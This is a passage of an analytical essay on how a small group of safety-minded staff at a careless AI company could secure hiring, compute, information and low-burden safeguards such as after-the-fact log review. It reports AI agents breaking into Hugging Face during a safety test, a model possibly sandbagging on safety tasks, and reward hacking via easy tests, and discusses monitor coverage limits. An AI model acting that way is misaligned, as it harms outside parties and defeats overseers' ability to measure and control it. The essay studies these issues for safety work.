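Shah also said that a flood of AI-assisted applications had made his team less likely to advertise jobs openly. A trap the team put in an earlier application form to catch AI systems also caught perhaps 5% of the human applicants. With fewer open calls, personal recommendations will probably matter more. That helps concerned people bring in others whose temperament they know, but also tends to produce groups of similar people.

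A careless company may have nobody who hires for concern about misalignment, so candidates have to get in on other merits. One commenter under Shlegeris's post feared that such a company might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause constant problems, and stop hiring them. Anyone who had written publicly about the danger would be easy to identify and reject. Those who still got in would have kept quiet about it, some of them because they are quiet by temperament.

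### Where concerned staff end up

When they choose for themselves, researchers concerned about safety probably join the companies where they add least. Farquhar and Shah offer recruits leadership support, strong colleagues, a shared mission, frontier models and plenty of compute. A careless company can match the models and compute, but can hardly match the rest. It cannot easily offer better pay either, since the Google job came with a salary of $262,000 to $365,000, a target bonus of 25% and equity. A researcher with offers from both kinds of company would have to choose the careless one for the good they might do there, even though it is the worse job.

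The staff counts are consistent with this. Of the technical safety researchers at the four companies in the narrow 2025 estimate, 44% worked at Anthropic and under 6% at Meta. Anthropic also had 32% of the safety staff in Glass.ai's broader count, which covered xAI instead of Meta. These figures don't prove that candidates' preferences are responsible, because a company that cares about safety also creates more safety jobs, and researchers can join Meta or xAI only if those companies have openings.

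There is less evidence on movement between companies. Farquhar and Shah write, without giving numbers, that many former members of their team still work full-time on safety, some elsewhere in Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other places. Shah's interviewer had the impression that Anthropic was hiring "hand over fist", and Shah confirmed that Google DeepMind was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. If those impressions are right, the company with the most safety staff in both counts was also among those hiring fastest.

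Departures probably add to the imbalance, because people leave unpleasant workplaces sooner, but their effect on the quality of those who stay is unclear. One commenter suggested that people who quit may have been achieving less with their safety work, since insiders know their own prospects best. On that view, the effective people remain, but those who remain might equally be the ones who mind the company's conduct least. The commenter also doubted that everyone who cites safety when leaving is being honest, since it sounds better than failing to meet the company's expectations.

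### Choosing a company and a role

For an individual, the useful comparison is between particular jobs. One participant in the discussion asked whether a person would help more by doing the easy things they could do at a careless company without upsetting anyone, or by working elsewhere, and thought the answer depended on the person. Shlegeris offers to discuss individual cases with people who are thinking of leaving an AI company.

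The criteria above suggest where different researchers should work. A theorist who needs good collaborators and hates meetings will probably do more at a careful company or an independent organisation, on research that others can adopt. Someone who enjoys making other people's ideas work in a messy system and can stand being ignored for months would add little at a company that already has dozens of such people. If even a few concerned researchers chose employers this way, a careless company would get a better group than Shah's random ten without anyone organising it.

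Sometimes the best job to apply for is outside the safety team. Shah recommended an engineering job in AI control on Google DeepMind's security team as "hugely impactful". The Google job in training is also outside his team, but involves working with his team to turn alignment research into practical training. People in such jobs can already change the systems that a safety team would have to ask about.

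At a company with almost no safety team, a security or infrastructure job may be the only realistic way in, because the company needs that work done regardless of its views on misalignment. An engineer who already maintains the logs of what internal AI agents do is well placed to add a check for sabotage. But the manager will expect the engineer to do infrastructure work, so a candidate should find out before accepting how much of the week would be left for safety work.

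## The computing power and information insiders need

Even an insider who works on safety full-time can't do much with only an ordinary laptop and a chat window. The ten people in Shlegeris's scenario want to gather evidence of risk, install safeguards and do alignment research, and each job requires different things from the company.

### What each kind of access makes possible

The group needs to test models before release to gather evidence of risk that will persuade managers, who can dismiss a bad result from last year's model by saying the new one is better. An unreleased model that staff already use may also be the first that can do serious damage. Anthropic argues that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. This argument serves Anthropic's interests because the company builds such systems, but it is hard to dispute here, since researchers can't test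 a model without access to it.

Tests only show how a model behaves when it is being tested. To learn how it behaves in ordinary work, the group needs records of internal use, including the instructions employees gave, the actions AI agents took and the reasoning the agents wrote out. These records can be enormous. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions they made that month, which comes to over 21,000 blocked decisions. Another system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Ten people could read that many cases, but they would need access to the records to know the cases existed.

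Some evidence about a model is known only to the people who use it all day, and a safety team that never talks to them would miss it. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, reviewed this argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. According to the review, most of the tests of autonomy had already become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

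The group needs access to the company's code to install safeguards. If it can't change the software that carries out an agent's commands, it can only send suggestions to the people who maintain that software. It also has to talk to the maintainers, because the code doesn't show which parts they plan to replace.

Safeguards also depend on advance notice. Suppose the group needs six weeks to adapt a monitor to a new kind of agent but hears about the agent one week before staff start using it. The group must then ask for a delay or let the agent run unmonitored for five weeks. OpenAI gave earlier involvement as a reason for putting its safety teams under a research executive in 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products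 and launches.

Alignment research needs the most access, because researchers have to find out which part of training produced a behaviour before they can fix it. Engineers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a researcher can test these to find out when the behaviour appeared. If the behaviour persists once it has appeared, each test can halve the range to search, so five tests are enough to find the right stretch of training out of 32. The researcher can then look at the training data and logs for that stretch to see what the model was learning from and which answers earned a reward. Without checkpoints, data and logs, researchers can describe a bad behaviour but can mostly only guess at its cause.

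To test a fix, alignment researchers have to retrain the model, at least in part, and retraining usually takes far more compute than questioning a finished model. A shortage of compute hurts their work first, because people gathering evidence can run fewer tests and people installing safeguards can choose ones that need less compute.

### How much compute ten people would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten insiders having 3% of the company's compute budget. In the comments under *Ten people on the inside*, a participant who had argued for raising the number to 3% said that ten people among 1,000 researchers might naively expect 1% of the compute. They could get more because many of their requests would be obviously reasonable and justifiable on several grounds. The participant's examples were monitoring internal use, training a model to give forecasts or advice, and using models to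 do safety research. A manager who doesn't care about misalignment might still want the forecasts.

Shah also starts from 1%, but lowers it to 0.3% for ten randomly chosen researchers, for two reasons. A safety team does not train the company's biggest models, so it uses less compute than researchers who do. The company also presumably finds the team's work less useful than its other researchers' work, because otherwise those researchers would already be doing safety work.

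Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, also found 3% implausible. He suggested multiplying any estimate of a company's compute spending by 3%, then asking whether a rushed, unreasonable company would give that much money to people working on a topic it didn't care about, at the expense of people working on topics it did.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research compute and an advanced chip costs $3 an hour. Both numbers are invented.

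| Basis of the estimate | Share | Value per year | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's assumption | 3% | $300 million | about 11,400 |
| Share of headcount | 1% | $100 million | about 3,800 |
| Shah's estimate | 0.3% | $30 million | about 1,100 |

Under Shlegeris's assumption, each of the ten gets $30 million of compute a year. His 3% is also more generous than it looks in the table, because it is a share of all the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. If research takes half of the total, 3% of the total equals 6% of research compute.

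Companies have little compute to spare. In an April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked why OpenAI had dropped video generation, and Brockman answered that the company would not have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. According to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026), he later called allocating compute the hardest problem at OpenAI and said that "Mark or Jakob" decides where research compute goes, presumably meaning Chen and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. At a company run this way, the ten would have to persuade one or two executives to take chips away from somebody else.

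Shah's estimate is easier to believe, partly because a few large training runs probably use most research compute, leaving less for individual researchers' experiments. If those runs take 70% and 1,000 researchers share the rest equally, ten safety researchers get 0.3% of the total. The 70% is also an invented number, but wherever a few large runs use most of the compute, a team's share of it will be smaller than its share of the researchers.

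Shah did not think the exact number mattered much, because he thinks people can do useful safety work with 0.3%. This seems right for most of what the ten want to do. With 1,100 chips running all year, they could test models extensively and run training experiments on smaller ones. They could not train a new frontier model, so an alignment idea would get a full-scale trial only if the people responsible for the company's main training runs agreed to include it.

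### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI once promised a safety team much more than this. In July 2023 it announced its Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, though people often shorten it to 20% of the company's compute, as The Next Web does. If the company kept buying chips, the promised amount would be a shrinking share of its total.

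OpenAI also never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year. If the team gets 20 units each year, it has 80 unit-years over the four years; if it gets 5 units each year, it has 20. The company has 1,500 unit-years in total if its capacity doubles every year (100 + 200 + 400 + 800), and 4,000 if it triples every year. The table gives the team's share of the company's four-year total.

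| Meaning of the pledge | Capacity doubles each year | Capacity triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% each year | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Hatfield-Dodds said that 3% of a company's compute is probably more than OpenAI had promised the team. On these numbers, he is right unless the promise meant 20% each year and capacity grew fairly slowly.

Whatever OpenAI meant, it reportedly did not keep the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it got far less than 20% in the company's compute budget, which management reassesses every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings, but management routinely rejected this team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that other executives, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer,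 took part in the decisions.

All of these sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But when Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, shortly before OpenAI closed it, he wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the beginning.

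Kahn gives no figure for what the team received, so his report doesn't show whether 0.3% or 3% is the better guess. Both are far below 20%. But managers turned down this team's requests even though it had about 25 people left at the end, a co-founder as one of its original leaders, and a public promise that managers could be embarrassed for breaking. A team of ten without those advantages should not plan on getting 3%.

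Despite the shortage, the team published a paper in December 2023 on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, though one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This fits Shah's view that a little compute is enough for useful work, at least if the ten are willing to give up the experiments that need the most compute.

### Figures from 2026

Anthropic has since reported that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it classed compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today notes that Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of effort,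 because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The figures cover only one week, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety.

The 6% covers all of Anthropic's safety work, so ten people would get only part of it. If it were divided equally, their share would be 1.5% using the narrow count of 40 staff, or 0.5% using the broader count of 119. Anthropic called even the broader count too low, so the real share may be smaller. A careless company would presumably give ten safety researchers less than Anthropic does.

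In August 2026, OpenAI published a much larger figure, but for a running expense rather than a research budget. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Overhead that high would still be a problem for a small group that wants to install monitors. If a monitor uses a fifth as much compute as the work it monitors, a team with 0.3% as much compute as that work uses can monitor only 1.5% of it, and a team with 3% can monitor only 15%. The ten would need a monitor that uses much less compute, or the company would have to pay for the monitoring.

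A company may well agree to provide the compute if it wants the monitor for its own reasons. OpenAI accepted the 20% within weeks of discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This somewhat supports the argument behind the 3% estimate, that managers will approve safety work that also solves another problem. But the compute would go to the company's monitoring system, and the ten insiders could not use it for their own experiments.

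Outsiders cannot currently check any of these figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all its computing jobs, recording the chip-hours and type of work for each. With agreed rules for sorting the entries, the companies' figures could be compared.

### Why information is harder to get than compute

A team knows how much compute it has and when a request for more has been refused. But it can't ask for a document it has never heard of, and it may never find out that a meeting took place. Hundreds of people hold the information the ten insiders need, so no single executive could hand it all over even if they wanted to.

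Much of this is nobody's fault. In the comments on Shlegeris's post, Shah said that poor information flow is the default at any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people, and that companies have to fight it actively but the flow remains bad even when they do. He said he might be relying too much on his experience at Google, but he would bet that more Anthropic and OpenAI employees would mostly agree with him than mostly disagree. News can easily get lost even when nobody means to hide it. If it has to pass through three people, and each passes it on 70% of the time, it arrives only about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%).

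The ten can ask around for information, but Shah counts having to "bug other people" for it as one way safety work makes life harder for colleagues. A group with little goodwill can't put the same questions to 20 teams every month. Direct access to the records removes the need for these questions, so there is good reason to ask for it early, before there is a dispute about any particular project.

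Companies also silo information deliberately, so that staff in one part cannot see what another part is doing. One commenter, who had heard that this already happens to some extent, said it could prevent a ten-person safety team from auditing risky work directly. The team would have to find someone on each project to do it for them. If 20 teams were doing risky work, they would need 20 volunteers, each checking their own team's project, and most of those volunteers would answer to a manager who wants the project to succeed.

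There are good reasons for siloing, and people worried about catastrophic risk should accept some of them. A company that lets every employee see everything makes it easier for a spy to steal its models or methods. AI agents often work with an employee's permissions, so an agent with hostile aims could also use a safety researcher's broad access. The ten might have more success asking for read-only access for two or three named people, with a log of everything those people open.

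Companies will probably restrict the most sensitive facts to fewer and fewer senior staff as the stakes rise, so a senior member or ally is also valuable for what they hear. But this person may not be free to tell the others, in which case only one member of a group of ten would know about a danger that the other nine could help with.

Employment does not guarantee any of this access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. An ordinary employee may well have less access than those teams. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) mentions offices, access badges and company laptops for the evaluators, but what they can open on those laptops depends on their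 permissions.

### A small project out of sight

In the worst case, the ten have good access only to a part of the company that no longer matters. The commenter who raised siloing also imagined AI systems doing so much of the work that a tiny trusted group within the company could build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) without telling anyone else. Leaders might choose this because they feared leaks or wanted to seize power.

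None of the three jobs would then cover the dangerous models. The ten could honestly report that the models they had tested looked safe, and colleagues might find this reassuring. Their monitors would watch agents doing routine work, while the trusted group used more capable agents elsewhere. The group might still use the ten's alignment research, but the ten would not know whether it had, or whether the methods worked on the new models.

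The commenter gave no example of such a project, and AI systems probably can't yet replace enough people to make one practical. By Anthropic's measurements, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction under human oversight. Anthropic says Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the areas it measured, so many people still have to know what the company is building. If the trend continues, the number who have to know could fall quickly. The ten would be unlikely to remain among them, because a leader choosing a few people to trust with a secret has little reason to include someone known for objecting.

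The chips would be harder to hide. Training a frontier model takes a large share of a company's compute, and somebody has to allocate and maintain the machines. If thousands of chips disappeared from the ordinary research budget, the infrastructure staff would notice, although managers could tell them it was a routine training run. An insider who maintains the computing clusters might suspect a secret project before anyone on the safety team does.

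## What safety measures cost everyone else

With compute and information, the ten people can build a safeguard, but their colleagues largely decide whether it stays in place. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris says a measure will survive at a careless company only if it uses little compute and has low compliance overhead, which means it creates very little extra work for people outside the team that runs it.

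A safety measure can easily use little compute and still bother researchers, or the reverse. A form that researchers have to fill in before every experiment uses no compute, but hundreds of people would soon want to get rid of it. An AI model that reads the company's logs every night may use a lot of compute without most researchers noticing.

Compliance overhead also differs from the "safety tax" that Karnofsky discussed with Wiblin, which is the competitiveness a whole company gives up. The overhead falls on particular people. Suppose a measure takes half the working time of a five-person team in a company of 5,000. The tax is very low, at 0.05% of the company's working time, but those five people now have a strong reason to campaign against the measure, and hardly anyone else has a reason to defend it.

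### Keeping the complexity inside the team

Shlegeris suggests designing safety measures so that only the safety team has to deal with the complicated parts. He thinks a technique that is tightly coupled to other people's work will probably have to be very simple. This reasoning made him more enthusiastic about AI control research that lets a single team handle most of the complexity, which he believes many, though not all, control techniques allow.

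Suppose the team wants to find out whether AI agents are inserting flaws into the company's code. It could ask every engineer to mark which code an agent wrote and explain what it does, which would be simple to set up, but engineers would hate it. The team could instead copy the agents' logs every night and analyse them with its own models, scoring rules and tests. This takes far more work to build, but engineers only have to leave the logs where the team can read them, and they can keep working if the analysis crashes.

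When a safety team of ten builds systems that spare its colleagues work, the team has to maintain those systems itself. It also has to keep up with changes that other teams make without telling it. If an engineer renames a field in the logs, the team's analysis may stop finding anything without anyone noticing, and a team with little influence can't insist that others keep the format stable. The team will probably think of many more such systems than it can keep running.

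One commenter under the post was willing to accept weaker safeguards in exchange for lower costs. The commenter had less hope for a more demanding approach to AI safety than for Shlegeris's, because a technique only helps if companies adopt it in time.

### The objection that everything gets in someone's way

Shah's biggest objection to the scenario, by far, was that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone's workflow unchanged. He expected that Shlegeris was vastly underestimating the complexity of production systems (the software that serves real users) and of the companies that build them, and the number of constraints they work under.

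Shah explained what he meant in more detail in an interview with 80,000 Hours later that year. Researchers who propose a safeguard usually measure whether it solves the problem, but he wants them to consider several possible drawbacks as well, including the compute it uses and the latency it adds, which is the time a user spends waiting. He thinks a safeguard is probably a non-starter if it does a lot of extra work after the model has written an answer and before the user sees it.

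He also counts organisational complexity. His example is a safeguard that has to read the model's internal computations and also needs a change to the scaffold, the software around the model. Many teams have to find time for such a safeguard. If four teams each have an 80% chance of doing their part this quarter, the chance that all four do is only 41%. A monitor that runs while the model is in use and alerts some team is much easier to install.

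Shah also counts the time that colleagues spend answering questions. If each of the ten asks two colleagues a day for 15 minutes of help each, the group uses five hours of other people's time every day before it has changed anything.

Hatfield-Dodds agreed with Shah, because people tend to leave a barely working system alone unless the benefit of a change justifies the risk of breaking it. This is a problem for safeguards against scheming, because the engineer who agrees to one may never see any result if it works, but everyone will quickly notice if it breaks the system.

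One reply was that Shah was generalising too much from Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies. Shah had also said he might change his mind about a company that was enough of a do-ocracy, for example one willing to ignore laws. Someone asked which laws he meant, since the ten would mostly be working on internal deployments.

Both replies are partly convincing. A younger company with fewer products probably has fewer constraints than Google, and a tool that only employees use doesn't have to work in dozens of languages. But Hatfield-Dodds works at Anthropic, so the objection doesn't come only from experience at Google. Working on internal tools also shifts the burden from customers to colleagues, and the group depends on those colleagues being patient.

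Part of the disagreement is about how much extra work counts as a burden. Almost any safeguard takes somebody a few minutes, so Shah is close to right if even that counts. Shlegeris asks for measures that are "very easy to comply with", which allows a little extra work, and engineers already put up with passwords and code review. Nobody in the discussion could say how much extra work a careless company would tolerate from a group it doesn't value.

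### Reviewing the work afterwards

Shah later edited his comment to qualify his objection. He could imagine the ten monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact, so that nobody would have to wait for their review. He thought this would still make some people's work harder, but probably not by much, so the problem seemed surmountable. He thought it would help if the group also produced analyses that even an unreasonable company would find useful.

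Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each start four runs a day, where a run is one job that an AI agent carries out. If a check adds five minutes to each run and the researchers wait for it, each loses 20 minutes a day. Together they lose about 333 hours a day, the working time of about 42 people on eight-hour days.

Suppose instead the safety team reviews the same 4,000 runs afterwards. Software scans all of them and flags 1%, and someone on the team spends 15 minutes on each of those 40 runs. This takes 10 hours a day, or one hour for each of the team's ten members. Researchers still lose a little time, as Shah expected. If the reviewer has to talk to the researcher about half of the flagged runs, for ten minutes each, researchers lose a total of 3.3 hours a day, which is 1% of the time they lose under the first method.

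Reviewing runs afterwards takes fewer hours overall unless the software flags more than a quarter of them. But the team's ten people, working eight hours a day, have only 80 hours, so they can review at most 8% of the runs even if they do nothing else. If the company's agents start doing ten times as many runs, reviewing 1% of them takes 100 hours a day. The team then needs software that flags a smaller share without missing the runs that matter.

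The second method also has a drawback, because it finds harm after it has happened. If an agent deletes some data and a reviewer reads the log the next day, an engineer can probably restore a backup. If the agent has copied the model's weights to a computer outside the company, the reviewer can raise the alarm and help fix the security flaw, but the copy is already out of the company's control.

The team could therefore ask for an advance check only on runs that could do something irreversible. If those make up 2% of runs, or 80 a day, the five-minute checks take researchers 6.7 hours a day, on top of the 3.3 they spend answering questions.

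| Method | Colleagues' time per day | Safety team's time per day | When it finds a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every run first | 333 hours | Not counted | Before the run |
| Review every run afterwards | 3.3 hours | 10 hours | After the run |
| Review every run, and check the riskiest 2% first | 10 hours | 10 hours | Before the riskiest runs, after the others |

The mixed method works only if someone correctly identifies the risky runs. Researchers in a hurry would have a reason to call their own runs harmless, since that saves them five minutes.

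Anthropic has described a much larger version of this problem in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to adopt as its models become more capable. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic argued that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, which could mislead people about the risk. Anthropic also argued that it would fall behind less responsible companies if it slowed down to add safeguards and they did not.

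Anthropic moved away from hard commitments in February 2026. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic has since stated more clearly that it can pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

A disruptive rule could plausibly make a company less honest, although that conclusion is also convenient for the company. The ten would face the same problem. If colleagues lose two months of work whenever someone declares a model dangerous, they will question the evidence much harder than if they lose a day. The company could reduce the amount of work lost, or give the decision to somebody whose own work would not suffer, but the second option takes more authority than the ten have.

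### Who bears the cost

Most of the measures the ten might try fall mainly on one group of people.

| Kind of measure | Who bears most of the cost | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Testing finished models and reviewing logs | The safety team | Staff time |
| Running monitors | Whoever pays for compute | Chips that other projects want |
| Adding training data or changing the training | The people who train the model | The risk of making it worse at something else |
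| Tests that must finish before a release | The people launching the product | Delay |
| Limits on what staff and their AI agents can open or do | Everyone who uses internal tools | Time spent asking for permission |
| Filters on a product's answers | Customers | Slower answers and refusals of harmless requests |

The first kind is the safest for a group with little goodwill, and the second depends on the group's share of compute. The others need somebody else's cooperation. Shah's interview includes several examples of how such cooperation works at Google DeepMind, where the leadership is more sympathetic than it would be at Shlegeris's careless company.

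Shah counts new training data among the easier things to contribute, along with metrics, tests and monitors. But a dataset added in the later stages of training sometimes makes the model worse at something unrelated, and then the company can't use it. He would find a dataset fairly compelling if its makers could show that it improved a safety metric by a decent amount without harming three other metrics that it might obviously have affected. As in Shlegeris's solution, the people who want the change do the checking themselves before they ask anything of the people who train the model.

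When a safety problem appears in a product already in use, Google mostly changes filters outside the model rather than the model's weights. Engineers can aim filters at particular prompts and update them much more easily. Shah adds that filters can't solve every problem. For example, a filter can block a dangerous answer, but it doesn't change the model.

Tests before a release can delay the launch, and companies try to launch a model as soon as possible after finishing it. Shah thinks the main problem with requiring such tests before launch is that the company then has a strong incentive to make them fast, although his team could probably make better ones with more time. The team can push for longer, but only up to a point.

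To avoid delaying launches for dangerous-capability tests, Google has left a safety margin and accepted recent results from earlier models. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, the company sets its alarm at 60, and models gain at most 10 points a month. If an earlier model scored 55 a month ago, the new one can score at most 65, which is still below 80, so the company can launch it without waiting for a new test.

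The saving depends on steady progress. Shah considers a sudden jump in capability unlikely because progress has been fairly smooth so far. But he thinks progress could become very fast in calendar time once AI systems do much of the research. In the example, the 20-point margin between the alarm and the danger lasts two months at 10 points a month. If progress became ten times faster, the margin would last about six days.

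Shah makes an exception for tests of how a model tends to behave, because small changes in the later stages of training can change behaviour a lot. Google runs some of these tests before any launch, for example to see whether a model will help write a suicide note or incite violence, and he says it won't launch a model that does badly enough. He thinks a misaligned model can more easily cause trouble inside the company, where it has more permissions. Holding up the public launch for a misalignment test does little to prevent that, so he thinks the group would annoy the launch team for very little benefit.

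Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 fast development and soaring compute costs were also straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models, just as the models' capabilities were becoming harder to measure. The article appeared a week after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test. Much of the burden fell on Hugging Face, an outside company that had no say in the test. Companies will accept expensive measures after such incidents, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work.

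### Costs that buy little safety

Some measures place a heavy burden on colleagues without making anything much safer. Shah divides the safety community's requests into measures that matter for safety, which he wants companies to take, and burdens that a company accepts to show allegiance to people worried about existential risk, which he refuses. His example of the second kind is a company announcing that it spent 1,000 hours deciding what to do with a model. Some of those hours might have gone to paid contractors whose opinions the company then ignored.

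In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, a former OpenAI employee similarly admitted that many policies pushed by safety people, including some of the employee's own, had been "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for keeping up a pretence. The employee saw the policies as useful costly signals but not useful for what they directly achieved. There were only a few policies the employee really wished OpenAI would adopt immediately, most clearly better security.

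Shah's interviewer replied that outsiders can only judge how a company will behave later by how it behaves now, so its willingness to make sacrifices is some evidence. This is a reasonable defence of using sacrifices as a signal to outsiders, who have little else to go on. It works less well for the ten insiders, because they already know what their company is like, and wasting their colleagues' time makes it harder to get their help later.

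The ten can also be wrong about what helps. Two or three years before the interview, some safety researchers wanted companies to add more alignment papers and blog posts to the data used in the first stage of training, so that the model would be better at helping with alignment research. Shah says opinion has since roughly reversed. Researchers now worry that a model could learn from such texts to act like a malicious AI, or learn about the safeguards it would have to evade. A group that had used up its goodwill getting the material added would now have to ask the same engineers to remove it.

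### Measures that also help the product

Colleagues accept extra work more readily when they benefit from it. One commenter suggested that the ten look for safety measures that also make the company's main product more useful, for instance by catching failures such as jailbreaks.

A company's interest in a safety measure can change quickly, as it did with jailbreak defences at Google DeepMind. A year or two before the interview, people cited how easily models could be jailbroken as evidence that companies were bad at aligning them. Shah says the company hadn't tried to stop jailbreaks, because it didn't think its models were capable enough for serious misuse. By the time of the interview it was trying, and he said it would definitely use outside research on the problem. This gives the ten a reason to keep a working version of an unpopular measure ready, since they may not have time to build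 one when managers suddenly want it.

Other measures help the product by improving the training. Shah's team has published MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method for preventing some kinds of reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. With honest tests, its program passes 40% of the time, and with very easy tests it always passes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, the reward for passing also counts towards writing the tests. Easy tests earn 1 point and honest tests average 0.4, so the model learns to write easy ones. With MONA, an overseer scores the tests separately by how useful they are likely to be, and the program's later success adds nothing to that score. If the overseer gives honest tests 0.8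 and easy tests 0.3, the model learns to write honest ones. If the overseer can't tell them apart and gives both 0.8, the model at least has no incentive to write easy ones.

A customer who pays for working code doesn't want a program that passed only because its tests were easy, so the company has its own reasons to prevent this. Shah also guesses that, at current levels of capability, the method would make models better overall, though the paper mostly did not address this question. The overseer can say which steps were good and which were bad, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning provides only a single reward at the end. But the method needs a lot more human input, and it can discourage a brilliant step if the overseer doesn't understand why it is brilliant. A safety researcher who proposed it would therefore be asking colleagues for a good deal of work, though they might get a better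 model in return.

Shah's much less ambitious idea is to add useful analyses to the review of internal AI use. The logs that might reveal sabotage also show which agents get stuck, repeat work or waste compute. A manager who doesn't believe in scheming might still read a weekly report on wasted compute, and would then have a reason to keep the logs available. The team should also be open about looking for sabotage, because a manager who finds out later is likely to trust the team less.

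But the more a measure helps the product, the more likely the company is to adopt it without the ten. They are needed most for measures with no commercial benefit, such as looking for signs of scheming in a model that customers like and that has never done anything wrong. To get those measures adopted, they have to persuade people to give something up.

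## How insiders change a company's decisions

A measure that burdens colleagues usually needs approval from people with more authority than the ten have. Insiders can seek that approval by producing evidence, holding a formal role in release decisions, persuading people informally or working with other staff. If these fail, they can warn people outside the company.

Since writing his post, Shlegeris has become less keen on having a few people apply techniques that demand little of the company, and keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices for safety. He describes the simplest way to do this as a negotiation in which employees who might otherwise quit get the company to accept safety measures up to some total burden, and choose which ones. Because they work there, they can choose well and check that the company keeps its word. Regulators and the public mostly can't, so a company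 that only wants to satisfy them may adopt measures that look reassuring but do little.

### Producing evidence of risk

Shlegeris points out that if a company's leaders share the insiders' values and only doubt the danger, they will be grateful to whoever convinces them. He also expects the evidence to be confusing enough that companies can partly discredit it.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 2% chance that the company's new model is scheming. The safety team runs a test and gets a result that is ten times as likely from a scheming model as from a harmless one. The odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, so his estimate should rise to 17%. But he may suspect that this team would have found something alarming in any model. If he thinks the result is only 1.5 times as likely from a scheming model, his estimate rises to just 3%. The team can prevent some of this discounting by asking him before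 the test which result would worry him, because he will find it harder to dismiss a result he named himself.

A careless company may block such research or its publication, and may also distrust research done elsewhere, as a commenter on *Ten people on the inside* feared. It can block the work because it controls the models, the compute and permission to publish. Its managers can always dismiss outside results by saying that another company trained its model differently.

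The ten can partly avoid both problems by letting outsiders develop the tests, as with safeguards. An insider then only has to repeat a published test on the company's own model. This doesn't require a special budget, and managers can't dismiss the result by saying the team invented the test to frighten them. Routine monitoring also produces evidence as a by-product, and a company that relies on its monitors for other reasons can't easily ban them. The company can still keep the results secret, in which case they may persuade its own managers but won't help anyone at other companies.

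Evidence may also become harder to produce as models improve, because a capable model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. According to the news site Transformer, the company wrote in the accompanying safety document that it probably couldn't catch the model sandbagging if the model tried to hide it. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said publicly that he was "very worried" the model was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it didn't like. OpenAI relies mainly on the model's alignment, for which it published extensive and fairly encouraging test results, and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. Williams may be right, but a model that sandbags successfully gets the same score as one that can't do the task, so a sceptical manager has little evidence to act on.

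### A formal role in release decisions

A safety team with a formal role can at least be sure that whoever decides on a release sees its results before deciding. The role may be purely advisory, like that of Shah's team at Google DeepMind, or include the power to block a launch. In either case, the team needs the finished model early enough to test it, and a standard set before the results come in.

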